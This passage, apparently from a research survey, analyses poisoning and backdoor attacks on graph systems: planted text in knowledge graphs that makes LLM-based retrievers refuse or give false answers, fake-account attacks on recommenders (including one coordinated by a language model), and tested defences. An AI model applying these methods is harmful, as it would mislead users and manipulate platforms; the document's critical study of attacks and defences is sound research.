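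Lyu and colleagues attribute the failure of text-only attacks to "semantic anchoring", in which the soft prompt keeps the model focused on the question, so it ignores instructions hidden in the text. In a small test with ten questions about Cornell, three systems that received only text followed a planted instruction, while G-Retriever and GNP answered normally. When the researchers replaced G-Retriever's soft prompt with zeros or random numbers, it also followed the instruction.

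However, those replacements also made G-Retriever fail on clean text. Its answer to a question about newspapers associated with Cornell was that there were none. The test shows that G-Retriever depends heavily on a meaningful soft prompt, but it is weaker evidence that the prompt specifically protects against instructions.

The protection also varies with the graph neural network. With two of the four networks the researchers tried, the fixed instruction produced refusals 44% and 62% of the time. It also produced irrelevant answers 81% and 74% of the time with those two, compared with 70% for BadSKP with each. The paper's claim that text-only attacks are largely ineffective against soft-prompt systems is therefore too broad.

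### How much does the trained module add?

In the frozen setting, BadSKP is an evasion attack through a database, and it lasts until someone removes the poisoned nodes. It isn't a backdoor in the sense of learned behaviour, because nobody trains a model on poisoned data. It still meets the practical aim of a backdoor, since accuracy on questions about other entities fell by at most five points.

The trojaned setting involves a planted behaviour, but the attack was hardly more successful there than in the frozen setting. On G-Retriever, the average refusal rate was 97% in the frozen setting and 96% in the trojaned setting, while the rate of irrelevant answers rose from 93% to 100%. The frozen setting is effectively a clean-model control, so its results suggest that most of the attack's success does not require a trained backdoor.

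Training the module could still help the attacker in a case the experiments leave out, where the victim fine-tunes the module after the attacker has chosen the text. Fine-tuning a clean module may stop that text from working, but the text might still work on a trojaned module. An experimenter could test this by fine-tuning both a clean and a trojaned module, then testing them with the same poisoned nodes.

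As with ROAR, the trigger is the subject of the question, so anyone who asks about Cornell will get the refusals, including testers and users who need the answer.

### The difference from planting false text

The poisoned text in BadSKP works through its effect on a vector, so it doesn't need to state a false fact about Cornell, and fact-checking could miss it. But the attacker can only make the system refuse or go off topic, which is much less than making it state a chosen falsehood.

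Attackers can make a knowledge graph system give false answers by planting false content. Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, target systems that build a graph from documents. They write text that corrupts relations shared by many questions, and report success rates of up to 98%. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) changes only a few words in the source documents and reports over 93% success at producing chosen answers. *KEPo* (2026) makes a false answer look like an update to a true fact. *RAG Safety* adds triples directly to the graph to complete a false chain of reasoning from the question to the attacker's answer. None of these attacks needs a planted trigger, because the system is designed to reason from the evidence it is given.

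### Triggers that an attacker can attach

Some models that combine graphs with language do have triggers separate from the subject of the query, but they output a category for a node. In *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (2025), the attacker uses a language model to rewrite a node's text and also links the node to trigger nodes. *Trojaning the Alignment*, whose attack also uses both text and links, reports preliminary tests suggesting that one of these alone may not be enough. On two datasets and three models, an existing graph-only attack succeeded 26% to 43% of the time, and a text-only attack 2% to 31%. Both also often ruined accuracy on clean data. According to the paper, the attacks often fail because these models learn to match each node's position in the graph with its text, so the unchanged half moves the prediction back towards the node's true category.

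An attacker who wanted to forge a fact with such a trigger would also have to control two entities. The most natural target would be a model that computes vectors for new entities from their neighbours and text, since the attacker could create one of the two entities and write its description.

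## How are graph recommenders made to push a chosen item?

A seller can permanently push an item in a graph recommender by opening fake accounts that click on or rate both that item and items real customers like. A backdoor promotes the item only when a trigger is present. Nearly all published attacks on graph recommenders promote items permanently, and only one, SNT-BA, seems to use a trigger.

### Steering a random walk

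Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, were the first to optimise fake accounts against a graph recommender. The system they attacked has no neural network. It takes a random walk that starts at a customer, moves to an item the customer rated, then to another user who rated that item, and so on. The higher a rating, the more likely the walk is to follow that edge. At every step, the walk also has a chance $\alpha$ of jumping back to the customer, which Fang and colleagues set to 0.3. The share of time it spends at each node solves

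$$p_u = (1-\alpha)\,Q\,p_u + \alpha\, e_u$$

where $Q$ holds the probabilities of moving between nodes and $e_u$ is 1 for customer $u$ and 0 elsewhere. The recommender lists the items with the largest shares, leaving out those the customer has already rated.

Suppose Ana has given a kettle four stars, and Ben has given four stars to both the kettle and a mug. Nobody has rated the lamp. The seller's fake account gives the lamp five stars and also rates one other item, called a filler item. The table shows how the choice of filler affects a walk from Ana:

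| Fake account's filler rating | Time at the mug | Time at the lamp | Ana's top recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fake account | 5.7% | 0% | mug |
| Kettle, 4 stars | 3.6% | 4.2% | lamp |
| Kettle, 1 star | 4.9% | 2.6% | mug |
| Mug, 4 stars | 5.8% | 1.1% | mug |

If the fake account gives the kettle four stars, a third of the moves that leave the kettle go to that account, compared with a ninth if it gives one star. If the account rates the mug instead, every route from Ana to the lamp passes through the mug, so the lamp still ranks below it.

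As in LightGCN, sharing a popular item gives an account little pull on any one customer, although popular fillers reach more customers.

To find good fillers among thousands of items, Fang and colleagues build the accounts one at a time. They treat the new account's ratings as continuous numbers $w$ between 0 and the maximum rating, and use gradients to minimise

$$F(w) = \|w\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{u}\sum_{i\in L_u} g(p_{ui}-p_{ut}), \qquad g(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x/b}}$$

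Here $L_u$ is customer $u$'s current list of recommendations and $t$ is the target item. The function $g$ is close to 1 when a listed item is far ahead of the target and close to 0 when it is far behind. With $b = 0.01$, as in the experiments, the mug's term in Ana's loss falls from 1.00 to 0.37 when the lamp overtakes it. The first part of $F$ penalizes rating too many items from the account.

The attacker keeps the ten items with the largest weights as fillers and draws a rating for each from the distribution of that item's real ratings. The optimisation therefore determines which items the account rates, but not the ratings it gives them.

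A random walk has no trained parameters, so the fake accounts take effect as soon as the shop recomputes it. Fang and colleagues call this attack poisoning, but the usual distinction between poisoning and evasion doesn't apply to it.

### Where "580 times" comes from

Fang and colleagues found that an attacker with 1% fake users could get an item recommended to 580 times more people. They measured this with the hit ratio HR@10, the share of normal users whose ten recommendations include the target item, on Amazon Instant Video, a small dataset with 5,073 users and 10,843 items. The targets were unpopular, with at most five ratings each, and the attacker knew every rating, the recommendation algorithm and its restart probability.

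Under these conditions, the average hit ratio rose from 0.01% to 5.76%. About 51 fake accounts raised a target item's audience from roughly half a user to 292 users, averaged over ten target items. The hit ratio grew by a large multiple because it started close to zero. That multiple is imprecise, since a starting ratio that rounds to 0.01% could put it anywhere between about 380 and 1,150.

Most of the gain needed no optimisation. Fake accounts with randomly chosen fillers reached 3.17%, about 317 times the clean rate. This isn't surprising in such sparse data. A typical user has about ten ratings, and 51 accounts with ten random fillers each would share an item with roughly a third of all users.

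On MovieLens 100K, where the average user has rated 106 films, the hit ratio for unpopular targets stayed at 0% when the attacker added 1% fake users with random fillers. Optimised fillers raised it to 0.42%, or about four users.

The optimisation also did not transfer to another kind of recommender. Fang and colleagues tested the same accounts on matrix factorisation, which learns a vector for each user and item without using a graph. With 1% fake users on the Amazon data, randomly chosen target items reached 41.6% of users with optimised fillers and 41.4% with random ones.

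More fillers did not always help either, and on MovieLens the hit ratio fell as the fake accounts rated more items. Fang and colleagues leave the reason open, but dilution probably contributes. An account that gives the lamp five stars and one filler four stars sends 56% of its outgoing moves to the lamp. With ten four-star fillers, that share drops to 11%.

### Contrastive recommenders are easier to manipulate

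Attacking a trained recommender such as LightGCN is harder to plan because fake ratings also change the vectors the model learns. The attacker has to alternate between training a model on the real and fake data and adjusting the fake data to promote the target item. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2023) use this approach in their CLeaR attack, described in *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks*.

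Contrastive recommenders add a second training task to the usual one. The model makes two slightly altered versions of each user's or item's vector and learns to keep them similar while pushing the vectors of different nodes apart. This tends to improve accuracy and makes the model less sensitive to noisy data.

The contrastive task also helps attackers, who usually want to promote unpopular items. In ordinary training, users' vectors gather around popular items and end up far from unpopular ones. The contrastive task spreads all the vectors out, which brings unpopular items closer to more users.

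CLeaR strengthens the effect through one part of its objective, which spreads the vectors more evenly by reducing their length along the direction in which they are longest overall. To find that direction with little computation, the attacker multiplies a random vector by $Z^\top Z$, where $Z$ is the matrix of all user and item vectors. If the vectors have a strength (singular value) of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a single multiplication scales the random vector's component in the first direction 100 times as much as its component in the second. The other part of the objective raises the target's score relative to the last item in each user's list.

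Wang and colleagues added fake users equal to 1% of the real ones, and gave each no more interactions than an average user has. They compared LightGCN with four contrastive models built on it. The table gives HR@50, the share of users with a target item among 50 recommendations:

| Recommender | DouBan, random attack | DouBan, CLeaR | Epinions, random attack | Epinions, CLeaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
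| LightGCN | 0.10% | 0.23% | 0.42% | 0.95% |
| SSL4Rec | 0.19% | 1.81% | 0.82% | 5.56% |
| SGL | 0.38% | 1.01% | 1.51% | 4.15% |
| SimGCL | 0.58% | 1.59% | 1.17% | 3.42% |
| XSimGCL | 0.59% | 1.00% | 1.61% | 4.70% |

Even the random attack worked two to six times as well on the contrastive models as on LightGCN. On Epinions, the choice of model mattered more than the choice among good attacks. CLeaR reached nearly six times as many users through SSL4Rec as through LightGCN, but the best earlier attack on SSL4Rec had already reached 5.12% of users.

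On Epinions, the spreading objective alone raised SSL4Rec's hit ratio from zero without an attack to 1.58%. The ranking objective alone raised it to 3.59%, and the two together raised it to 5.56%.

In CLeaR's main version, the attacker has full access to the victim model. When the attacker instead designed the fake users using a separately trained LightGCN, the hit ratio against SSL4Rec on DouBan fell only from 1.81% to 1.71%. All the victims in this test used LightGCN as their encoder, so the small drop doesn't show that the attack would transfer to a recommender with a different encoder.

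### Using a knowledge graph to choose plausible items

In *Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2022) propose using a public knowledge graph to choose fillers when the attacker can't see the ratings. If the target is a new pirate film, the attacker can use the graph to find other films with the same producer, actors or genre, whose viewers might like it.

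KGAttack builds each fake profile one item at a time, starting with the target. For each addition, it picks an item already in the profile as an anchor, collects items within two steps of the anchor in the knowledge graph, and adds one of them. Most profiles have 16 items. After every three fake users, the attacker checks the recommendations given to 50 "spy" accounts, and reinforcement learning rewards choices that put the target in more of those accounts' lists.

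Chen and colleagues tested KGAttack on PinSage, a graph neural network that computes users' vectors from their current neighbours. The model's parameters stayed fixed, so this was an evasion attack. The attacker could add 75 fake users. The table gives the target's HR@20:

| Attack | MovieLens-1M | Book-Crossing | Last.FM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 19.1% | 19.3% |
| Target and random items | 46.4% | 70.6% | 24.2% |
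| Target and random items nearby in the knowledge graph | 39.8% | 86.2% | 28.2% |
| PoisonRec (reinforcement learning, no knowledge graph) | 61.0% | 93.0% | 44.2% |
| KGAttack | 67.2% | 93.4% | 45.2% |

These rates look far higher than CLeaR's, mostly because the test is much easier. Chen and colleagues ranked the target among about 100 randomly chosen items rather than the whole catalogue. An item placed at random would make the top 20 about a fifth of the time, and without an attack the target did so at roughly that rate on Book-Crossing and Last.FM.

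In this test, an item would often make the top 20 if it ranked 700th overall among the 3,532 films in MovieLens-1M, or 60,000th among the 306,776 books in Book-Crossing. The results show that fake users can move an item far up a clean model's ranking, but they don't show that customers would see it.

The knowledge graph added little. KGAttack beat PoisonRec by about six points on MovieLens-1M and by one point or less on the other two datasets. On MovieLens-1M, choosing random items from the knowledge graph did worse than choosing them from the whole catalogue. That graph is so dense that an average film has 298 neighbours within two steps.

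Knowledge graphs seem more useful to an attacker when the target recommender uses one too. Chen and colleagues also poisoned the training data of KGCN, which passes messages over a knowledge graph of the items, and found that attacks using the graph did significantly better against this recommender.

### Fewer accounts and coordinated agents

Recent work tries to promote items with less effort or less risk of detection. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses fake users equal to only 0.05% or 0.1% of the number of real users. The attacker finds an item that is easy to promote and puts it in fake profiles together with the target, so that the recommender learns to associate the two. Mao and colleagues call the easy item a trigger, but it appears only in the training data and nobody has to activate it later, so the promotion is permanent.

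Ten fake accounts raised the target's hit ratio in the top 20 (HR@20) from zero to 1.14% on a dataset of Amazon books, while an earlier attack with the same number of accounts did not raise it. The hit ratios on this dataset are all multiples of 1/1,050, so 1.14% is probably 12 of 1,050 users. On MovieLens-1M, a single fake account seemed to raise one model's hit ratio from 5.82% to 6.20%, but two measurements of the clean model differed by more than this increase. The attacked models were matrix factorisation and two autoencoders, so the results are only indirect evidence about graph recommenders.

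*An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to coordinate a group of fake accounts. Some accounts test the platform's reactions, some promote the target, some imitate normal customers and some stay inactive. The language model changes their roles when progress slows or the platform seems to be filtering their ratings. Against a graph recommender, the accounts look for bridge items that connect the target to real customers, as the kettle does in Ana's case.

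On MovieLens 100K, their attack raised the HR@10 of unpopular targets to 4.0% against matrix factorisation, compared with 1.4% for the best earlier attack and 0.2% with no attack. They also reran earlier attacks on LightGCN. Random fake profiles put an unpopular item in front of 0.50% of users. CLeaR reached 1.39% and AgentSA, which uses a language model for each fake account, reached 1.42%, which is still only about one user in 70.

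Other attackers add text to make fake profiles more convincing. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) generates a written review for each fake rating, and these reviews could also persuade real customers.

*AlignPoison* (2026) is closer to a backdoor. It attacks generative recommenders, which produce the next item as a sequence of tokens, and promotes a target item when a chosen trigger item appears in a user's history. The attacker can only inject interaction histories and observe the system's output. The trigger is a popular item by default, so the attacker has little control over who activates it and when, as with ROAR's triggers.

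### SNT-BA: one fake user as the trigger

Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems*, describe SNT-BA as the first backdoor attack on a graph recommender. The attacker chooses 20 target items and a class of target users. When the attacker connects one fake user to all 20 items, those items should rise to the top of the target users' lists.

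A small neural network generates the fake user. It takes the average of the target items' vectors, $f_{s^*}$, and turns it into a vector for the fake user:

$$f_{u^*} = \sigma(f_{s^*}W_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

The generator and the recommender train together on three losses. All of them have the same form, $-\ln\sigma(\text{score that should be higher} - \text{score that should be lower})$:

| Loss | Should score higher | Should score lower |
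|---|---|---|
| Trigger | target items, with the trigger attached | other items of the same kind |
| Constraint | items of that kind, including the targets | items of other kinds |
| Recommendation | items a user chose | items the user didn't choose |

For example, if a target item scores 1 for a user and a rival scores 2, the trigger loss is 1.31. If the trigger raises the target's score to 4, the loss falls to 0.13. The total loss is the weighted sum $L = \alpha L_{\text{trigger}} + \beta L_{\text{limit}} + \gamma L_{\text{rec}}$.

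The constraint loss is meant to hide the backdoor until the attacker uses it. Repeatedly training on the trigger pushes the target users away from this whole kind of item, and a platform might notice that it had stopped recommending things those users used to like. On Yelp, these items had an exposure of 11.8% in a clean model. Even before the trigger was present, their exposure fell to 6.3% without the constraint and 10.0% with it. The other three datasets showed the same pattern.

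Li and colleagues tested only LightGCN. They report the share of target users they successfully attacked and the average share of target users' top-ten lists that target items occupied. They measure recommendation quality with HR@20, which here is how well the recommended list matches the items users actually chose.

| | Yelp | Gowalla | Amazon | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target users successfully attacked | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
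| Top-ten places taken by target items | 71% | 92% | 87% | 89% |
| HR@20, clean model | 34.1% | 53.2% | 20.1% | 76.1% |
| HR@20, backdoored model without trigger | 33.7% | 51.6% | 18.5% | 74.8% |
| HR@20, backdoored model with trigger | 32.5% | 50.0% | 17.1% | 73.2% |

The attack clearly controls the target users' lists. The claim that it lowers recommendation quality by only about 5% is less well supported. The losses are all below 3.5 percentage points, but on Amazon, HR@20 fell by 15% of its clean value.

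The quality measure is also doubtful. Li and colleagues define HR@20 as the share of the 20 recommended items that the user has interacted with. On Gowalla, the average user has 34 interactions, and a fifth of them, about seven, are in the test set. Recommending all seven would give an HR@20 of 35%, yet the clean model scores 53%.

The experiment may have counted interactions from training, or users with at least one hit. If it counted users, a user could lose most of their good recommendations without changing the score. This would help explain how target items could fill nine of the top ten places on Gowalla while HR@20 barely fell.

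Li and colleagues compare their attack, SNT-BA, which adds a single fake user, with attacks that add fake users equal to 5% to 20% of a user group. The comparison favors SNT-BA because the other attacks only add data. SNT-BA also trains the recommender on a loss that rewards promoting the target items, which a seller cannot do by opening an account.

A seller also cannot choose the account's vector, because LightGCN learns its users' vectors. Inserting $f_{u^*}$ requires access to the model, so SNT-BA seems better suited to an insider, or to a supplier who trains the model and can later alter the running system, than to an outside seller.

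### Would the fake user work on a clean model?

Li and colleagues test a clean model without the trigger and a backdoored model with and without it, but they don't report a control that tests a clean model with the trigger.

The missing test matters because LightGCN's formula suggests that a suitable fake user could work without any backdoor. Suppose the lamp has four real buyers, and the fake user, connected to 20 items, is its fifth neighbour. The fake user's message to the lamp then has a weight of $1/\sqrt{5 \cdot 20} = 0.1$. If the fake user's vector is (10, 0), the message adds (1, 0) to the lamp's vector in that layer.

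The lamp's score rises by 1 for Ana, whose vector is (1, 0), and doesn't change for Ben, whose vector is (0, 1). The real effect is smaller in LightGCN because it averages its layers. The attacker has promoted the lamp to customers like Ana by choosing a vector that points the same way as theirs, without changing how the model was trained.

A long enough vector could therefore put the lamp on Ana's list in a clean model. For a popular item with 99 real buyers, the weight would be only 0.022, so the vector would need to be about four and a half times as long. SNT-BA sets no explicit limit on the vector's length, although its losses penalise large parameters.

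KGAttack's results on PinSage are consistent with this. On MovieLens-1M, 75 simple fake users moved items far up the ranking without the model being trained on poisoned data. A single fake user would normally have much less effect, but those 75 could not choose their own vectors.

An experimenter could measure what the backdoor adds by optimising a fake user's vector against a clean LightGCN, with the same 20 links and the same maximum length. If that vector also took over the target users' lists, joint training would have added little.

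### What changes when the target must enter a top-K list

A link predictor with a cut-off of 0.5 uses the same threshold for every pair, but the score an item needs to enter a top-K list differs between customers and can change whenever the platform retrains the model. CLeaR's ranking objective therefore compares the target item's score with that of the last item in each customer's list. If $x$ is the target's score minus the last item's score, the attacker's gain is $x$ when $x$ is positive and $e^x - 1$ when it is negative.

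The gradient is 0.37 for a customer for whom the target is 1 behind, but 0.007 when it is 5 behind. The attack therefore concentrates on customers who are already close to seeing the target. This suits the hit ratio, which does not improve when the target rises but stays off the list.

The hit ratio also depends on how many items are recommended. With 3% fake users and randomly chosen targets, Fang and colleagues' attack on MovieLens had a hit ratio of 0.24% for one recommendation, 1.34% for ten and 2.43% for 20. CLeaR's results for 50 recommendations therefore can't be compared directly with Nguyen and colleagues' results for ten.

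An attack with several target items can succeed more easily, but its success rate is harder to interpret. If an attack counts as successful whenever any of 20 target items enters the top ten, it could succeed for every user while filling only one place in each list. For SNT-BA, Li and colleagues help address this by separately reporting the share of places that target items fill. They don't report how often each of the 20 items appeared, which a seller promoting only one item would need to know.

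Even a perfect backdoor has to displace an item the user might have wanted if the recommendation list is already full. Averaging recommendation quality over all users can hide this loss if the target users are a small group. It would be more informative to measure quality separately for target users, with and without the trigger, and to count how many of their previous recommendations disappeared.

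## Which defences have been tested, and what did they achieve?

A defender can clean the graph before training, alter the input when the model makes a prediction, or change how the model learns. Most tests against link-prediction triggers come from the papers that introduced the triggers, and those papers test only one or two simple defences. The most successful defence, T-Shield, restored much of a model's accuracy after an attack without a trigger, but it did far worse in a later test.

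### Removing edges between dissimilar nodes

In a graph with homophily, false edges often join nodes that have little in common. A defender can score each edge by the cosine similarity of its two nodes' features and delete the lowest-scoring edges. When the features are lists of words, cosine similarity is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two lists' lengths.

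This should expose the rare words of Sun and colleagues' shared node R more easily than the locally typical words of the homophily-guided attack's bridge nodes. Suppose R and every ordinary paper have ten words, and a bridge node has 20:

| Edge | Shared words | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| R to paper A | 0 | 0 |
| False edge from A to B | 0 | 0 |
| Real citation | 2 | 0.20 |
| Bridge node to A | 5 | 0.35 |

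The defender would delete R's edges first, but would delete the real citation before the bridge node's edges.

*Homophily-Guided Backdoor Attacks on GNN-Based Link Prediction* tested this defence on its own attack. Before training, the researchers deleted the 2% of edges connecting the least similar nodes and added the same number of edges between similar but unlinked nodes. The attack success rate consistently rose across the five graphs and four models. The researchers attribute the rise to increased homophily after the cleaning, because the bridge nodes exploit that pattern.

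Deleting the false edge between A and B may also have helped the attack. If the software stops passing messages along that edge but still labels the pair as linked, the model has to fit the label using the bridge node. If the software also drops the label, the model is no longer trained to predict the false link. The paper doesn't specify which happened.

Even a perfect clean-up of the training data would have lowered the attack success rate of 91.27% by only about 5 to 9 points, because bridge nodes alone fooled a clean GAE on roughly 82% to 86% of pairs in Cora. To lower it further, the defender would have to remove the bridge node that the attacker adds at prediction time, and a similarity check would probably miss that node.

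The researchers didn't test the defence on R, the trigger it suits best. The result would depend on how many real edges also join nodes with no words in common. On Cora, 2% of the training edges is about 92. If several hundred real citations also joined papers with no words in common, the defender would have to delete many of them to be sure of removing R's edges.

### Finding a trigger node by its number of links

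The same paper argues that R's many links make it an outlier that "basic graph anomaly detection techniques" could remove. It doesn't measure how often they find R, which depends on how the attacker chooses the poisoned pairs.

At a poisoning rate of 1%, R could have as few as eight links in Cora, which would hardly stand out, or nearly 690 in Physics, which would be easy to notice. An attacker could also replace R with nine identical nodes, each attached to three of the 27 pairs in Cora, so that none has more than six links.

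Link-Backdoor's two injected nodes are probably much easier to find. Zheng and colleagues argue that the attack is hard to notice because drawings of the graph with a trigger look much like drawings of the clean graph, but a hub is easy to overlook in a drawing of thousands of nodes.

Bridge nodes have only two links each, so counting links wouldn't expose them. A defender could instead look for edges whose endpoints have dissimilar features and share only one neighbour, which has no other links. Some real edges would also fit this description, so a useful test would measure how many real edges the defender loses for each false one removed.

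### Adding noise when the model makes a prediction

Zheng and colleagues tested one defence against Link-Backdoor. At prediction time, they randomly changed 10% of the injected nodes' features. This lowered the average attack success rate by 8.26 points. The drops were smaller on Cora (5.46 points), Citeseer (7.81) and Pubmed (3.80).

A simple example shows why the effect was small. Suppose 700 words each raise the target link's score by one unit when included in an injected node, and another 700 each lower it by one. An optimised node contains all the helpful words and none of the harmful ones, so it raises the score by 700 units. Changing 10% of the entries removes 70 helpful words and adds 70 harmful ones, which leaves 630 − 70 = 560 units, or 80% of the original effect.

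The noise also leaves all the trigger's links in place. The injected nodes still connect the two target nodes and send both the same messages, which can raise the score even when the words are random.

In this test, the defender knows which nodes the attacker injected, and could remove the whole trigger by deleting them. The small drop in ASR therefore shows that this kind of noise is a weak defence, but not that Link-Backdoor is hard to stop.

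The homophily-guided paper tested a version that doesn't need this knowledge, randomly changing 10% of feature entries across the graph. The ASR fell only slightly. The paper suggests that random changes rarely affect the bridge nodes, but this doesn't fit the test as described, because changing 10% of all entries would alter about 143 of the 1,433 entries for each bridge node in Cora.

Noise this heavy would also distort the real papers. A paper with 18 words would lose about two of them and gain about 140 false ones. Any two papers would then share around 14 false words by chance, so the model might predict more links with or without a trigger. The study reports only the ASR for this test, so it's unclear whether the trigger still worked or the noise itself produced some of the false links. Measuring AUC on clean pairs with the same noise would help settle this.

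For graphs that change over time, Chen and colleagues report that Dyn-Backdoor's attack success rate stayed above 90% under one possible defence, which they describe in an appendix. This can't be true of every model they attacked, because the success rate for hiding links in DynAERNN on the Radoslaw emails was 63.40% with no defence.

A simpler protection might be to keep a permanent copy of each snapshot as soon as it is recorded. Dyn-Backdoor changes links in past snapshots, so the owner could find any later edits by comparing the snapshots with their copies. But this wouldn't expose an attacker who created the trigger in real time, for example by actually sending the emails.

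### T-Shield: deleting unlikely events during training

Lee and colleagues designed T-Shield for models that process a graph as a stream of events, such as the Temporal Graph Network (TGN). During training, the model scores how likely each recorded event is, and T-Shield removes events that score below a threshold. The model's scores are unreliable early in training, so the threshold starts low and rises gradually.

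Some false events will still get through, so T-Shield also discourages sudden changes in a node's vector. It adds this term to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = -\sum_{(u,v,t)}\ \sum_{i\in\{u,v\}} e^{-0.01\,(t-t_i^-)}\cos\big(h_i(t),\,h_i(t_i^-)\big)$$

Here $h_i(t)$ is node $i$'s vector at time $t$, and $t_i^-$ is the time of its previous event. The loss is lower when the two vectors point in similar directions, and the exponential gives more weight to events close together in time.

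Lee and colleagues tested T-Shield against their own attack, T-Spear, which adds unlikely events to make a model less accurate in general. They also adapted two defences from static graphs. One filters events by cosine similarity. The other uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to keep the graph's broad patterns and discard finer detail. The table gives TGN's MRR, multiplied by 100, with three false events for every ten real ones:

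| Dataset | Clean data, no defence | T-Spear, no defence | Cosine filter | SVD | T-Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 80.5 | 60.0 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 76.1 |
| MOOC | 61.8 | 48.2 | 45.2 | 50.1 | 53.9 |
| UCI | 44.2 | 41.6 | 43.2 | 46.5 | 45.4 |

T-Shield recovered nearly four fifths of the lost performance on Wikipedia and about two fifths on MOOC. Across these datasets and three attack sizes, it raised MRR by an average of 11.2% over an undefended model. Filtering alone raised MRR by 11.0%, so the smoothness term added very little.

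On UCI, both SVD and T-Shield did better on poisoned data than the undefended model did on clean data. These methods may therefore improve the model in ways unrelated to the attack. Training T-Shield on clean data would show how much of its gain comes from removing false events.

The filter separated false events from real ones much better on Wikipedia (AUC 0.864) than on MOOC (0.674) or UCI (0.620). Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. T-Shield also helped most on Wikipedia.

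T-Spear is a favourable test for T-Shield because it chooses pairs that a surrogate TGN scores as unlikely to interact, and T-Shield deletes events that a TGN scores as unlikely. An attacker who knew about the filter could choose events with somewhat higher scores.

A backdoor might avoid the filter without any such change, because a trigger is designed to make a false link look likely. Suppose the threshold rises from 0 to 0.3 during training, following the kind of curve T-Shield uses. It reaches 0.1 after about 39% of training. If a poisoned event scores 0.1 at first, but the model has learned by then to give it 0.6, the filter never removes it. Lee and colleagues did not test T-Shield against triggers.

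### Why T-Shield failed in a later test

Pal and colleagues tested the same defences against LoReTTA, which replaces important events with false ones. They again used TGN and changed 30% of the training data. The ranges cover five versions of the attack:

| Dataset | Cosine filter | SVD | T-Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 17.9–32.1 | 40.3–48.9 | 9.6–11.4 |
| UCI | 7.4–8.1 | 33.7–34.5 | 5.5–6.1 |

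In a separate test where the attacker saw only part of the training data, an undefended TGN still had an MRR of 57 to 67 on Wikipedia and 32 to 36 on UCI. T-Shield therefore seems to have done much more damage than the attack.

Pal and colleagues attribute this to the filters deleting too many real events, as they found that only about 30% of the deleted events were false. If 30% of the training events are false, that is no better than deleting events at random.

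T-Shield's results are suspiciously low. If the test ranks each real link among 100 random alternatives, as Lee and colleagues' did, guessing gives an MRR of about 5.1. T-Shield scored barely higher than that on UCI, while SVD stayed above 33 on the same poisoned data. A threshold that deleted most of the training data could cause scores this low. Pal and colleagues compare all the defences with an undefended model trained on clean data, so their results don't show whether T-Shield, with these settings, would have scored this badly without an attack.

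The LoReTTA paper also tested four anomaly detectors, programs that look for unusual events in a stream. On UCI, the detector F-FADE found 44% of the false events from one version of the attack, and 98% of the events it flagged were false. Deleting everything it flagged would therefore remove nearly half of the poison and almost no real data. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that LoReTTA remains "practically undetectable".

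F-FADE did not do this well against every version. In another test on UCI, it found every false event, but only 26% of the events it flagged were false. The researchers also chose each detector's threshold using knowledge of which events were false. A real owner wouldn't know this and would probably get worse results.

### Teaching the model that a common neighbour is weak evidence

Cleaning or filtering the training data cannot stop a trigger that works on a model trained without poisoned data. The defender would have to change the rule the model learns from real data, for example by choosing different negative examples.

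With random negatives, a common neighbour raises the odds of a link in Cora to roughly 42:1. If the defender chose half of the negatives from unlinked pairs that share a neighbour, the proportion of negatives with a common neighbour would rise from about 1% to 50.5%. The odds would fall to 42:50.5, or about 0.8:1, so a common neighbour would no longer be evidence for a link.

Bridge nodes should then be much less effective on a clean model, but the model might also miss more real links. The defence wouldn't prevent a model from learning a rare-word trigger from poisoned pairs, so it would work best combined with data cleaning.

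### Softer labels for knowledge graphs

Defences for knowledge graph embeddings have received much less attention than attacks, according to a survey by Sharma and colleagues.

One possible defence is to train with soft labels. The owner gives each recorded fact a label such as 0.9, rather than the 1 that would treat it as certainly true. This limits how much the model changes to fit any one fact, including a false one.

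In the earlier example of Karl and the bank, one added fact lifts Bob's score above Joe's 1.5 after two training updates. A label of 0.9 only delays this:

| Updates | Bob's score, label 1 | Bob's score, label 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 1.22 |
| 3 | – | 1.48 |
| 4 | – | 1.65 |

With a label of 0.8, Bob's score would level off at 1.39, below Joe's. But if the owner softened every label equally, Joe's score would probably fall too. To protect the ranking, the owner would have to give suspicious facts lower labels than reliable ones, but many attacks use false facts that look plausible.

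Memariani, Röder and colleagues (2025) ask in *Link Prediction Under Non-targeted Attacks* whether soft labels always help when an attack isn't aimed at a particular prediction. Even a clear benefit there wouldn't show that soft labels protect one chosen fact, because average accuracy can stay high while the fact about Karl changes.

Training seems sensitive to changes in the labels. In *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks*, Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues (2024) changed the graph, parameters and labels of five embedding models on five datasets, without designing the changes to exploit the models. Changing the labels did the most damage and changing the graph did the least. But a model that withstands such changes to its graph can still be easy to attack. On WN18RR, for example, carefully chosen deletions damaged DistMult far more than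 random ones.

### Finding fake accounts in recommenders

A platform can look for fake users by comparing each account's ratings, timing and choice of items with those of normal customers. Accounts would be suspicious if they joined at about the same time, rated the same obscure product and had little else in common.

Fang and colleagues' attack on random-walk recommenders should be fairly easy to notice this way. In their test on Amazon data, the targets had so few real ratings that the new accounts would supply at least nine tenths of each target's ratings. Attackers can make this pattern less obvious by spreading the ratings over time or using fewer accounts. For the same reason, some accounts in Nguyen and colleagues' attack imitate normal customers.

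When fake users are rare, even a good detector can flag more real customers than fake ones. Suppose a platform has 9,900 real customers and 100 fake ones, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes but also flags 5% of the real customers. It flags 90 fakes and 495 real customers, so about 85% of the accounts it flags are real. It also misses ten fakes, which was enough to promote an item in *IndirectAD*.

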